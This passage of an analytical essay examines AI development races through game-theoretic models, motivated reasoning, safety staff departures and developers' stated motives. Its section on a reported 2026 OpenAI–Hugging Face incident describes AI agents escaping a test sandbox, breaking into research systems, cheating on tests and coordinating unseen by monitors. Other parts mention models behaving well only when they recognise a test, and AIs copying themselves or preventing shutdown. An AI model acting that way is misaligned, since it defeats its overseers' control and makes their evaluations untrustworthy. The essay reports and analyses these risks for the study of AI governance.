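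If the rival accelerates, c lowers an actor's payoff by the same amount whether the actor accelerates or holds back, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the rival holds back, c lowers the actor's payoff only if the actor accelerates. Once c exceeds 2.4, the prisoner's dilemma therefore becomes a trust game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues model the choice countries face before a race begins, while the cancellation argument applies to a race already under way, in which the rival will accelerate regardless. That distinction is fair, but countries can also change course during a race. In a second version of the RAND model, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries gain some benefit from less advanced AI in every round before it does.

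Suppose c is only 1, so a one-time decision would be a prisoner's dilemma. In each round without AGI, a country gets 1 if both hold back, 0.8 if both accelerate, and 1.2 if it accelerates alone. Each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country expects a total of 15 from continued restraint and 12.8 from breaking the agreement. If the chance is 70 percent, it expects 6.4 from restraint and 7.1 from breaking the agreement.

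The threat becomes less effective as AGI gets closer, because the game may end before anyone can carry it out. It also fails if a country can accelerate without its rival noticing. At that stage, only a large shared danger can keep restraint stable. In this example, c would have to be well above 1, and even then each country would need to believe the other was holding back.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful about repeated decisions. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds that repeating the game, powerful new weapons, and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make the competition worse. But Root finds that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

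### How bad the disaster must be

Roussel and colleagues calculate how large the cost of losing control must be before two states would agree to pause the development of superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, a safe loss 1 − W and a disaster −C. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything). There are two further variables: Δ is the leading state's advantage in capability, and σ measures technological uncertainty. If both states make the same choice, the leading state wins with probability

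1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

In this model, a state that races raises its effective capability by 0.15, but if it wins, its AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster. If a state that pauses wins, its AI carries no such risk. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but does so safely.

The table gives the payoffs for two equally capable states when the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. Racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

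| Cost of disaster (C) | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. If C is between 1.6 and about 8.9, a world they call Trust, each state pauses if it is confident enough that the other will too. The confidence required falls quickly as the disaster gets worse, from 79 percent when C is 2 to 20 percent when C is 5. Above 8.9, in Safe Harmony, each state pauses even if the other races. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a similar pattern for firms that can keep adjusting their pace.

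Safe Harmony exists because a state that pauses alone still has an 18 percent chance of winning. If it wins, there is no disaster, so pausing reduces the total risk of disaster from 15 to about 12 percent. In Tan's model, by contrast, waiting does not change the risk.

In the fourth world, Subversion, the leading state pauses and the other races. Suppose the leading state has a capability advantage of 0.2, which gives it an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. Its lead is large enough that it can be careful. The weaker state can raise its chance from 12 to 38 percent by racing alone, which is worth the risk as long as C is below about 3.6. If C is higher, both pause. Fear of disaster can therefore restrain the weaker state too, but it takes a worse disaster than it takes to restrain the leader.

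More uncertainty about the technology makes a pause easier to reach, because a state that races is less sure of winning. For two equally capable states, doubling the uncertainty σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the threshold for a stable pause from 1.6 to about 0.8. Reducing the winner's advantage W to 0.7 while keeping σ at 0.1 also lowers the threshold to about 0.8.

The 15 percent figure is a rough assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 people, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. But respondents were estimating the danger of advanced AI in general, and a pause might remove only part of it. If racing carried a 5 percent risk and gave a correspondingly smaller boost to capability, a joint pause between equally capable states would be stable only if C were above about 2.9.

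C also has to be large for the actor deciding whether to race. When the winner takes everything, the loser's loss (e) equals 1/(1 + C) in this model. A joint pause between equally capable states is stable only if e is below about 0.39, and each state pauses regardless of what the other does only if e is below about 0.10. A selfish ruler whose e is 1 has a C of 0, and so races no matter how many other people a disaster would kill.

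Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived danger is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These show concern, but they are weak evidence about C, because a government can pay for a safety institute without giving up any chance of winning the race.

### When the prize and the danger grow together

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to give the winner a decisive advantage should also expect it to be dangerous. A superintelligence that could overpower nuclear-armed states would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. Gaining such an advantage would also require progress too fast for rivals to keep up, which would leave little time to work out how to control each new system. In Tan's terms, a state that sets S at 0 because it expects the winner to dominate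 everyone should also expect a large D and a low π.

They also see no good way for the United States to avoid the risk of a Chinese attack on its project. China would have no reason to attack if it did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States could try to hide its project, but large data centres are hard to hide. China might also hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be too close for the United States to spare any time for safety.

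Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer that nobody build superintelligence. The states in their model care above all about their own survival, and each would race only out of fear that the other will. Katzke and Futerman mention the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the first atomic bomb and thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk igniting the atmosphere and ending human life. Their argument does not require states to put humanity first, as he did.

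Such states have less to gain from winning than Tan's do. If V is 20 instead of 100 in the earlier example, with D still at 1,000, restraint is better once q passes 0.03. But if a state wants supremacy for its own sake and values it at 300, it should deploy even if it is sure its rival will wait. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore strong against governments that say they are racing only to protect themselves, but much weaker against a ruler who wants to dominate the world.

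### Why the models disagree

The models differ in what the rival does and in what happens if both sides hold back.

| Model | What the rival does | Result of joint restraint | Effect of a larger disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Deploys anyway | Not possible | Does not affect the decision |
| Abraham and colleagues | Chooses its own pace | One country builds AGI more safely | Can make joint restraint stable |
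| Roussel and colleagues | Races or pauses | One state builds superintelligence safely | Can make a pause best even if the rival races |
| Katzke and Futerman | Races or holds back | Nobody builds superintelligence | Reduces the trust that restraint requires |

How much the fear of losing matters depends on what happens if both states hold back. If nobody builds AGI, nobody loses, so this fear cannot make joint restraint unstable. It only makes each state demand more assurance that its rival is holding back. But if one side will win even when both hold back, a state that does so could still end up under its rival's control. It then has a reason to break an agreement even if its rival is keeping it, and the shared danger must be large enough to outweigh that reason for restraint to last.

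Tan argues that the cancellation still holds with more players, because each would suffer the same disaster. But once waiting is an option, extra players make restraint harder, because all of them have to hold back. If each of ten rivals has an independent 90 percent chance of waiting, all ten will wait slightly less than 35 percent of the time. With V at 100 and D at 1,000, that is slightly too low, so a self-interested state should deploy. With D at 10,000, a 3.5 percent chance would be enough, so the state should wait.

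## How known risks come to be ignored, and what follows

The calculations so far assume the size of the danger is known, but a real developer has to estimate it and may get it wrong. A developer can ignore a risk in three ways. It can leave out harm to others, as a purely selfish developer always does. It can weigh a risk to itself and accept it because it wants the prize more. Or it can fail to see the risk, sometimes because nobody looked for it.

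Failing to see a risk is a mistake even by a selfish developer's own standards. In the earlier example, where rushing raised the chance of disaster from 5 to 30 percent, an actor with a loser's loss (e) of 0.5 would accept at most a 21 percent chance, so it should hold back. If it mistakenly believes the chance is only 15 percent, it will rush, and its true expected payoff will fall from 0.713 to 0.63. Better information would stop this actor, but not one with an e of 1, which gets a higher expected payoff from rushing even at 30 percent.

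### Why a developer may misjudge the danger

People with a stake in an answer tend to find evidence for it. In one study in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, researchers offered 58 people money to take a gamble and let them choose an adviser first. Participants chose the "Bold Advisor" 29.7 percent of the time when the offer was 30 euros or less, and 47.4 percent of the time when it was 70 euros or more.

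Some of that change may be sensible, because missing a good gamble costs more when the pay is high. But a sensible person would also put less trust in a bold adviser's encouragement, so the average belief that the gamble would pay off should have stayed at 50 percent. It was 48.9 percent at low pay and 56.6 percent at high pay. An AI company can also choose its advisers, by deciding which outside evaluators to invite and which of its own researchers to listen to.

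Fear can distort judgement too. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 people in total tried to recognise patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. People were worse at recognising those patterns than the others, especially when the patterns were ambiguous. Paying them for accuracy helped only if more effort could make the pattern clearer. The effect disappeared when they stood to gain money instead of losing it. Evidence about the safety of future AI is both frightening and ambiguous, like the patterns that people misread in these experiments.

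Loyalty to a group also affects what people believe. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) asked 3,364 Americans to judge whether political headlines were true. Paying them for correct answers reduced their partisan bias by only about 30 percent. Something similar may happen between rival companies or countries. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead.

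Laboratory volunteers have far less at stake than the head of an AI company, and higher stakes might make people think harder. The review *Motivated Cognition in Cooperation* cites some studies in which rewards for accuracy reduced self-serving beliefs and others in which even high stakes made little or no difference.

### Tests that nobody wants to fail

A developer that finds a serious fault has to delay its launch, explain the delay to investors and perhaps redo months of work. It therefore has a reason to stop testing as soon as the results are good. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* gives the example of patients, who are less likely to seek a second opinion after good news than after bad. This can be reasonable rather than wishful, since a terrible diagnosis is often rare and so more likely to be mistaken, but checking only the bad news makes any test less reliable.

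Suppose that a new AI system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. A test passes safe systems 90 percent of the time and unsafe ones 30 percent of the time. If the system passes on the first attempt, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 8 percent. Now suppose that the developer always accepts a pass but repeats a failed test up to twice, in case something went wrong with the test. If the attempts are independent, an unsafe system has about a 66 percent chance of passing at least one of them. A system that passes under this rule has about a 14 percent chance of being unsafe.

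Testing can slow an actor down in a race, and it can also seem pointless. In David Tan's model, a state may prefer to deploy first even if a disaster is very likely. It could then make the same decision whether tests showed a 20 percent risk or an 80 percent risk. If testing takes time, such a state does better not to test, unless the results would help it repair the system before its rival deploys.

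### Who leaves and who stays

A company can also become more confident because its doubters leave. Suppose that 30 of its 100 researchers think the next system is too dangerous to launch. If 15 of them resign and the company replaces them with people who don't share that view, the share of doubters falls from 30 to 15 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind and the system is no safer.

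Several people responsible for safety left the leading developers in 2026. In one week in February, at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI announced their departures, for varying reasons, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left after a reorganisation that put the safety teams under a vice president of both research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

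Coxon's resignation attracted the most attention. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports his complaint that the two companies were focused on beating each other. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would force it to cut corners later.

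David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In October he wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down."

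Resignations are imperfect evidence, because the people who leave often have the strongest objections, and some leave for reasons unrelated to safety. Robinson's account is stronger evidence than most, because he oversaw the reports in which OpenAI described the risks of its own models. OpenAI's reply also has some support, since the company had paused part of its training that summer, though only after a serious incident.

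Many of those who stay acknowledge the danger openly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by estimating a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making sure it acts as people intend. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd given the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026).

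Companies also publish reports on the risks of their models, including the one Anthropic issued in August 2026. At least some developers, then, have weighed the danger and stayed in the race, perhaps because they expect someone less careful to take their place. But a company can be open about the risk of extinction and still miss a particular fault in the system it is training, because engineers can't use a general estimate of 10 percent to work out where to look.

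### The most optimistic developer moves first

Even if developers have no bias at all, the first to launch a dangerous system will probably be one that has underestimated the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group of N actors, any of whom can take an action that affects everyone. Each estimates the action's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose that the action is in fact harmful and that each actor has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

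1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of five developers independently has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging a system safe, the chance that at least one does is 58 percent. With ten developers, it is 82 percent.

This result arises even though all the actors want what is best for everyone and underestimate the action's value as often as they overestimate it. These errors don't cancel out, because a developer that is too confident can launch a system that endangers them all, and developers that are too cautious cannot stop it.

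Self-serving beliefs make the problem worse. The 16 percent figure comes from a case in which the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If a stake in success raises every developer's estimate by 0.5, each has a 31 percent chance of misjudging the system, and the chance that at least one of the five does rises to 84 percent.

Real developers use similar methods and tests, so their errors are not independent. If all five always made the same error, the chance of a mistaken launch would stay at 16 percent, but none of them could warn the others when they were wrong.

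An actor can correct for the curse by asking why nobody else has gone ahead. If others could have acted and chose not to, they probably saw a danger it missed. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four actors should go ahead only if it estimates the value of doing so to be above 1, rather than 0. If the true value is −1, this lowers the chance that anyone goes ahead from 50 to about 9 percent. In a race, developers are likely to do the opposite. They may mistake a rival's caution for slowness, and if they expect the rival to launch soon, they have reason to lower their own standards.

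The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar situation in 1939. He realised that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

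### From haste to disaster

Testing is an obvious place to save time because it delays a product that is otherwise ready to sell. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing time from months to days. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports OpenAI's response that its practices were still "really rigorous" and that such descriptions were not very fair. But in a 2026 memo quoted in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter.

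If a fault shows up on average once in 30 days of testing, 90 days of testing has a 95 percent chance of revealing it, and 5 days has a 15 percent chance. A developer can make up for some of the lost time by running more tests at once. That doesn't help if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, which Coxon described as "just a daily fact" of working with current AI.

The developer can save more time by letting AI build the next AI. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has seen the change from inside, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this is the main reason AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. As AI does more of the research, people see less of how each new model came about, and a fault in one model may pass to the next. Suppose that each generation has a 5 percent chance of acquiring a serious fault that nobody notices. The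 chance of at least one such fault in a year is 19 percent with four generations a year and 34 percent with eight, even if the developer checks each generation as carefully as before.

The developer may then deploy a model whose faults it has found but not understood. If a model deceives its users, for example, engineers can train it until the deception no longer appears in tests. This training may have removed the cause of the deception, or it may only have taught the model to hide it. Finding out which could take months. If a competitor is about to launch, a manager who wants to believe the problem is solved can point to the latest test results. The danger can begin before any customer uses the model, because the developer's staff may already have given it access to their computers and to the training of its successor.

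None of this need end in disaster if the developer can correct its mistakes. OpenAI has long released systems and then improved their safeguards when problems appear. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as AI becomes more capable. Trial and error works well for a chatbot that gives bad advice, because the company can withdraw it the same day. It fails if an AI has copied itself to computers its developer does not control, or can prevent its own shutdown. By then a government may also depend on the system for defence and hesitate to switch it off while a rival's is still running.

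### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of some of its AI agents for several days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says this happened while the company was testing its models' hacking skills with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers, and they shared discoveries on a message board they improvised, all without being told to.

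OpenAI had early signs of the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using such a message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how serious this was, and the tests resumed after repairs. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

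The incident is therefore a clear case of a company knowing about a general kind of risk but failing to look for it in a particular place. According to OpenAI, the incident did not affect its customers' data, and Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet. One of the outside investigators, in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

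It is much harder to establish whether competition caused it. OpenAI blames flaws in the models' training, missing safeguards and poor communication between teams, and does not mention its rivals. A company in a hurry might well leave monitors off its internal tests, but a company with no competitors might do the same if its staff assumed that a test environment was secure. Robinson's description of a company sprinting between launches makes haste a plausible contributor, but it does not show that anyone skipped the monitoring to beat a rival.

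The people best placed to answer have a stake in the answer. OpenAI would look worse if it admitted to cutting corners. Amodei, who warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, although he adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened there. The independent investigation is little help on this point. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They studied how the agents behaved from 26 June to 13 July, a period that began a month after OpenAI's staff saw the first signs.

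OpenAI's response is some evidence against Tan's prediction that a warning shot would do little to slow a race. The company paused part of the training of its latest models, moved staff to safety work and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it describes as significant cost. A company that cared only about being first would have fixed the security holes and carried on training. But repairing its systems also protected OpenAI from further break-ins, and a pause of weeks or months is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the race.

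### When the AI works as intended

A race can also end in catastrophe without any technical failure, if the winner's AI does what its owner wants and the owner wants lasting power over everyone else. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this counts as a safe win because the payoffs leave out everyone who is not on a team.

An owner could use AI to seize power even if nobody overlooked a fault in it, but some of the mechanisms that lead people to ignore risks also make this more likely. A founder can sincerely believe that the world would be better off under their control because that belief suits them. If the researchers who would have objected have already resigned, fewer people remain who might refuse to help or warn the public. Ordinary safety tests may not help, because an AI that carries out its owner's plan to seize power would pass any test of whether it follows instructions.

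Suppose the winner's AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a technical disaster and, if it works, a 25 percent chance that its owner uses it to take lasting power. The owner is endangered only by the first risk, but everyone else faces both, so their total chance of catastrophe is 40 percent. If better engineering halves the technical risk, the owner's danger falls from 20 to 10 percent, but everyone else's falls only to about 33 percent. If a more reliable AI also makes a takeover more tempting, raising the chance of one from 25 to 35 percent, everyone else's danger rises to about 42 percent, slightly higher than before the engineering improved, while the owner's stays at 10 percent.

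## Other explanations of the race, and what developers' conduct shows

Few AI developers admit to wanting permanent power. They usually give other reasons for hurrying, and several of these could cause a race even if nobody were selfish. The real reasons matter because people with different motives respond differently to danger. An agreement that reassures a frightened government might do nothing to slow a company that needs revenue.

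### Five reasons to hurry

| Motive | What the actor wants | If the danger seems greater | What would end the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish pursuit of control | Lasting power, or safety from a rival's power | Holds back only if its own expected loss outweighs the prize | An enforceable agreement, or a share of the prize for the losers |
| Ordinary commerce | Profit and market share | Responds to likelier accidents more than to bigger ones | Rules or liability that apply to every competitor |
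| Keeping a worse actor from winning | A careful and decent winner | Speeds up if it sees the rival as the main danger | A rival it trusts, or a joint project |
| State security | Survival and independence | Seeks an agreement if the rival might keep one | Inspection, and guarantees for whichever state loses |
| Saving lives sooner | Early cures and prosperity | Slows down if waiting makes AI safer | Evidence that delay saves more lives than it costs |

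A company can race without any hope of domination, because the first good product wins customers. Suppose that a company worth $300 billion can earn an extra $5 billion by launching early, but this adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that would bankrupt it. The expected loss is $3 billion, so it launches. If the chance of an accident rises to 2 percent, the expected loss is $6 billion, and it waits. Raising the damage to everyone else from $1 trillion to $20 trillion would not change its decision, because the accident would bankrupt it either way.

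A developer that wants to stop a worse actor may fear that its rival would use a working AGI to oppress people, which raises the loser's loss (e). It may also fear that the rival is careless, which makes a disaster seem more likely if the rival wins. *Keep the Future Human* argues that every company and country in the race is betting that it would be the best holder of the power AGI brings.

States can race for security even if none wants to conquer anyone. Anthropic makes the American case for such a race, arguing that democracies must lead in AI so that they, not authoritarian regimes, shape the rules. A government has more reason to seek an agreement if accidents seem more likely, but more reason to hurry if a rival's AGI seems more powerful.

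People who believe that delaying AGI means more deaths can weigh those deaths against the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay means 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a year's delay prevents more deaths than it adds if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. For anyone who also counts future generations, an even smaller reduction would justify the delay.

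This motive, like the selfish hope of a longer life, explains haste better than it explains a race. Someone who only wants early cures would have reason to start a competing company only if they also believed that the existing companies were too slow or couldn't be trusted.

### The saviour premium

Distrust can give a well-meaning developer a stronger reason to race than selfishness would. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan calls this extra reason the saviour premium. If both sides' AGI is equally dangerous and the rival will deploy anyway, the size of the disaster cancels out of the decision. Tan now supposes that an actor believes its own AGI would be safe with probability π_self, and its rival's with a lower probability, π_rival. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the actor's gain from leading instead of following is

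π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival),

where V is again the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it and D the cost of a disaster. The last term is the saviour premium. Suppose that V is 100, I is 10, D is 1,000, and the two chances of safety are 0.8 and 0.7. The actor's private gain is then 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and the saviour premium is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. If D doubles, the premium rises to 200, while the private gain stays at 70. The actor would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it, because its expected payoff would be −210 from leading and −300 from following.

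A selfish actor can feel this pressure too, because a careless rival could kill it. But D is larger for someone who also counts other people's deaths. If a selfish founder sets D at 100, the premium is only 10. A founder with the same beliefs who cares about everyone, and so sets D at 1,000, has a stronger reason to rush.

Each side may also believe that it is the more careful one. If each side's AGI has a 75 percent chance of being safe, but each puts its own chance at 80 percent and its rival's at 70, each sees a premium of 100 when the true premium is zero. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who founded xAI. They cannot all be right that their own company is the safest. One of Tan's examples fits the formula poorly. Altman argues that AGI led by the democratic United States is the only hedge against authoritarian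 alternatives, which is mainly a claim about who would hold power rather than whose AI is more likely to malfunction.

Like the cancellation argument, the saviour premium depends on the rival going ahead whatever the actor does. Let q again be the chance that the rival will wait if the actor waits, and let joint waiting be worth 0. With the numbers above, the actor should wait if q is above 0.57, compared with 0.35 when the two sides are equally safe. If D is 10,000, these thresholds fall to 0.36 and 0.035.

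Greater danger therefore still favours restraint, but much less than it does between equals. However large D becomes, the actor's threshold never falls below one third, because deploying replaces the 30 percent risk it fears from its rival with a 20 percent one. Sharing safety methods could help more than warning about the size of the disaster, because the saviour premium would disappear if the actor could raise its rival's chance of safety from 0.7 to 0.8.

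### What OpenAI's founders feared

Some of the best evidence about developers' motives comes from private emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015, seven months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. His message contains both premise 4 and the wish to keep a worse actor from winning.

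*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects other messages that show how strongly Musk shared this fear. In February 2016, he wrote that Google's AI company DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A few days earlier, he had told his colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That may be sensible for a company that wants to stay ahead, but if every developer overestimates its competitors, they will all race harder than the facts justify.

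By September 2017, the founders had begun to fear one another. Two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk that OpenAI's proposed new structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had told them he did not want such control, but that the negotiations had shown them it was extremely important to him. They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create.

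In the same email, they told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of money in two or three years influence their own decisions. Musk replied the same day that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

Later accounts of Musk's motives come from his opponents in court. OpenAI says he left because he did not get majority ownership and full control. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman testified in May 2026 that Musk had once suggested he might pass control of OpenAI to his children. The 2017 email is better evidence, because Sutskever and Brockman wrote it while they still hoped to work with him.

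Even that email records only what two worried colleagues thought Musk wanted. Many founders insist on running their companies without planning to rule anyone. The emails show fear of domination by others much more clearly than a wish to dominate, but that fear is enough to start a race. It also leads people to found competing companies. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI. In most versions of the models above, each extra developer makes the race more dangerous.

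### Anthropic's reasons for building frontier models

Anthropic is a useful test case because its leaders warn about AI more than most of their competitors do, yet it builds some of the most capable models. Its founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021, according to Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic set out to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, so that others would compete to be safe, a strategy Amodei calls a race to the top.

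This rationale combines nearly all the motives in the table. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he feels this urgency personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He also fears worse actors. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", and named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. Commercial success is supposed to be a means to these ends, but a company that needs commercial success to influence others will hire, sell and raise money much like one that wants success for its own sake.

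The strategy makes the race safer only if competitors copy Anthropic's precautions more than they speed up to keep pace with it. There is some evidence of copying, since Huamani reports that OpenAI joined Anthropic in promising outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But OpenAI made that promise after a serious incident of its own, when it had other reasons to reassure the public. Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

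### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. They described each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

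The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies believe they are in a race and have no reliable way to stop it together. It doesn't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game, since the players in both would welcome joint restraint. It is also evidence against the idea that the signatories want supremacy above all else, since someone who did would not want a joint slowdown. But signing required little sacrifice, and employees cannot commit their companies to a slowdown.

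Two months later, Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their faults. Faster progress and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident changed his mind. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. By the arithmetic above, a two-year delay that led to 60 million deaths would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. His change of mind is therefore consistent with a sincere wish to save lives.

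Amodei's proposal also fits a wish to stay ahead. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work in its offices and check its safety practices. But Amodei wanted the slowdown itself to be coordinated among companies in democratic countries, followed if possible by an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

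Altman and Musk supported Anthropic's CEO the same day, according to Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026), and so did Hassabis. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers, after years of feuds, all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Huamani reports that some other technology leaders objected to the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

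In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. In Karpf's account, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the sale. Karpf argues that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because governments would make its competitors adopt tests and audits that it already uses.

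Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent. If they earned far less than the staff beside them, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earned as much, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron's books before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal. He thinks bank supervisors are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

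Self-interest explains why the leader would ask everyone to slow down, but it less easily explains why competitors would agree, since a slowdown might end their chance to overtake the leader. They may have been frightened too. They may also have wanted to look responsible after the summer's incident, or expected that no binding agreement would follow.

Suppose an observer thinks a leading developer is equally likely to be sincere or just protecting its lead. If 90 percent of sincere leaders and 60 percent of self-serving ones would call for a joint slowdown, hearing the developer make that call raises the chance that it is sincere from 50 to only 60 percent. Slowing down unilaterally would be much stronger evidence. If 20 percent of sincere leaders would do it but only 1 percent of self-serving ones, seeing it would raise the chance from 50 to about 95 percent.

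Some of these motives therefore lead to the same public conduct. A leader who fears a disaster and one who wants to stay in first place would both propose a joint slowdown. Someone who wants influence over safety and someone who wants profit would both build the best models they can sell, and a founder who distrusts everyone else may demand as much control as one who loves power. To tell them apart, an observer would need to see a choice where the motives would lead to different actions, such as whether a developer stays slow while a less careful rival overtakes it. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 is the closest example, though OpenAI's motives were mixed too.

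### Races with human players

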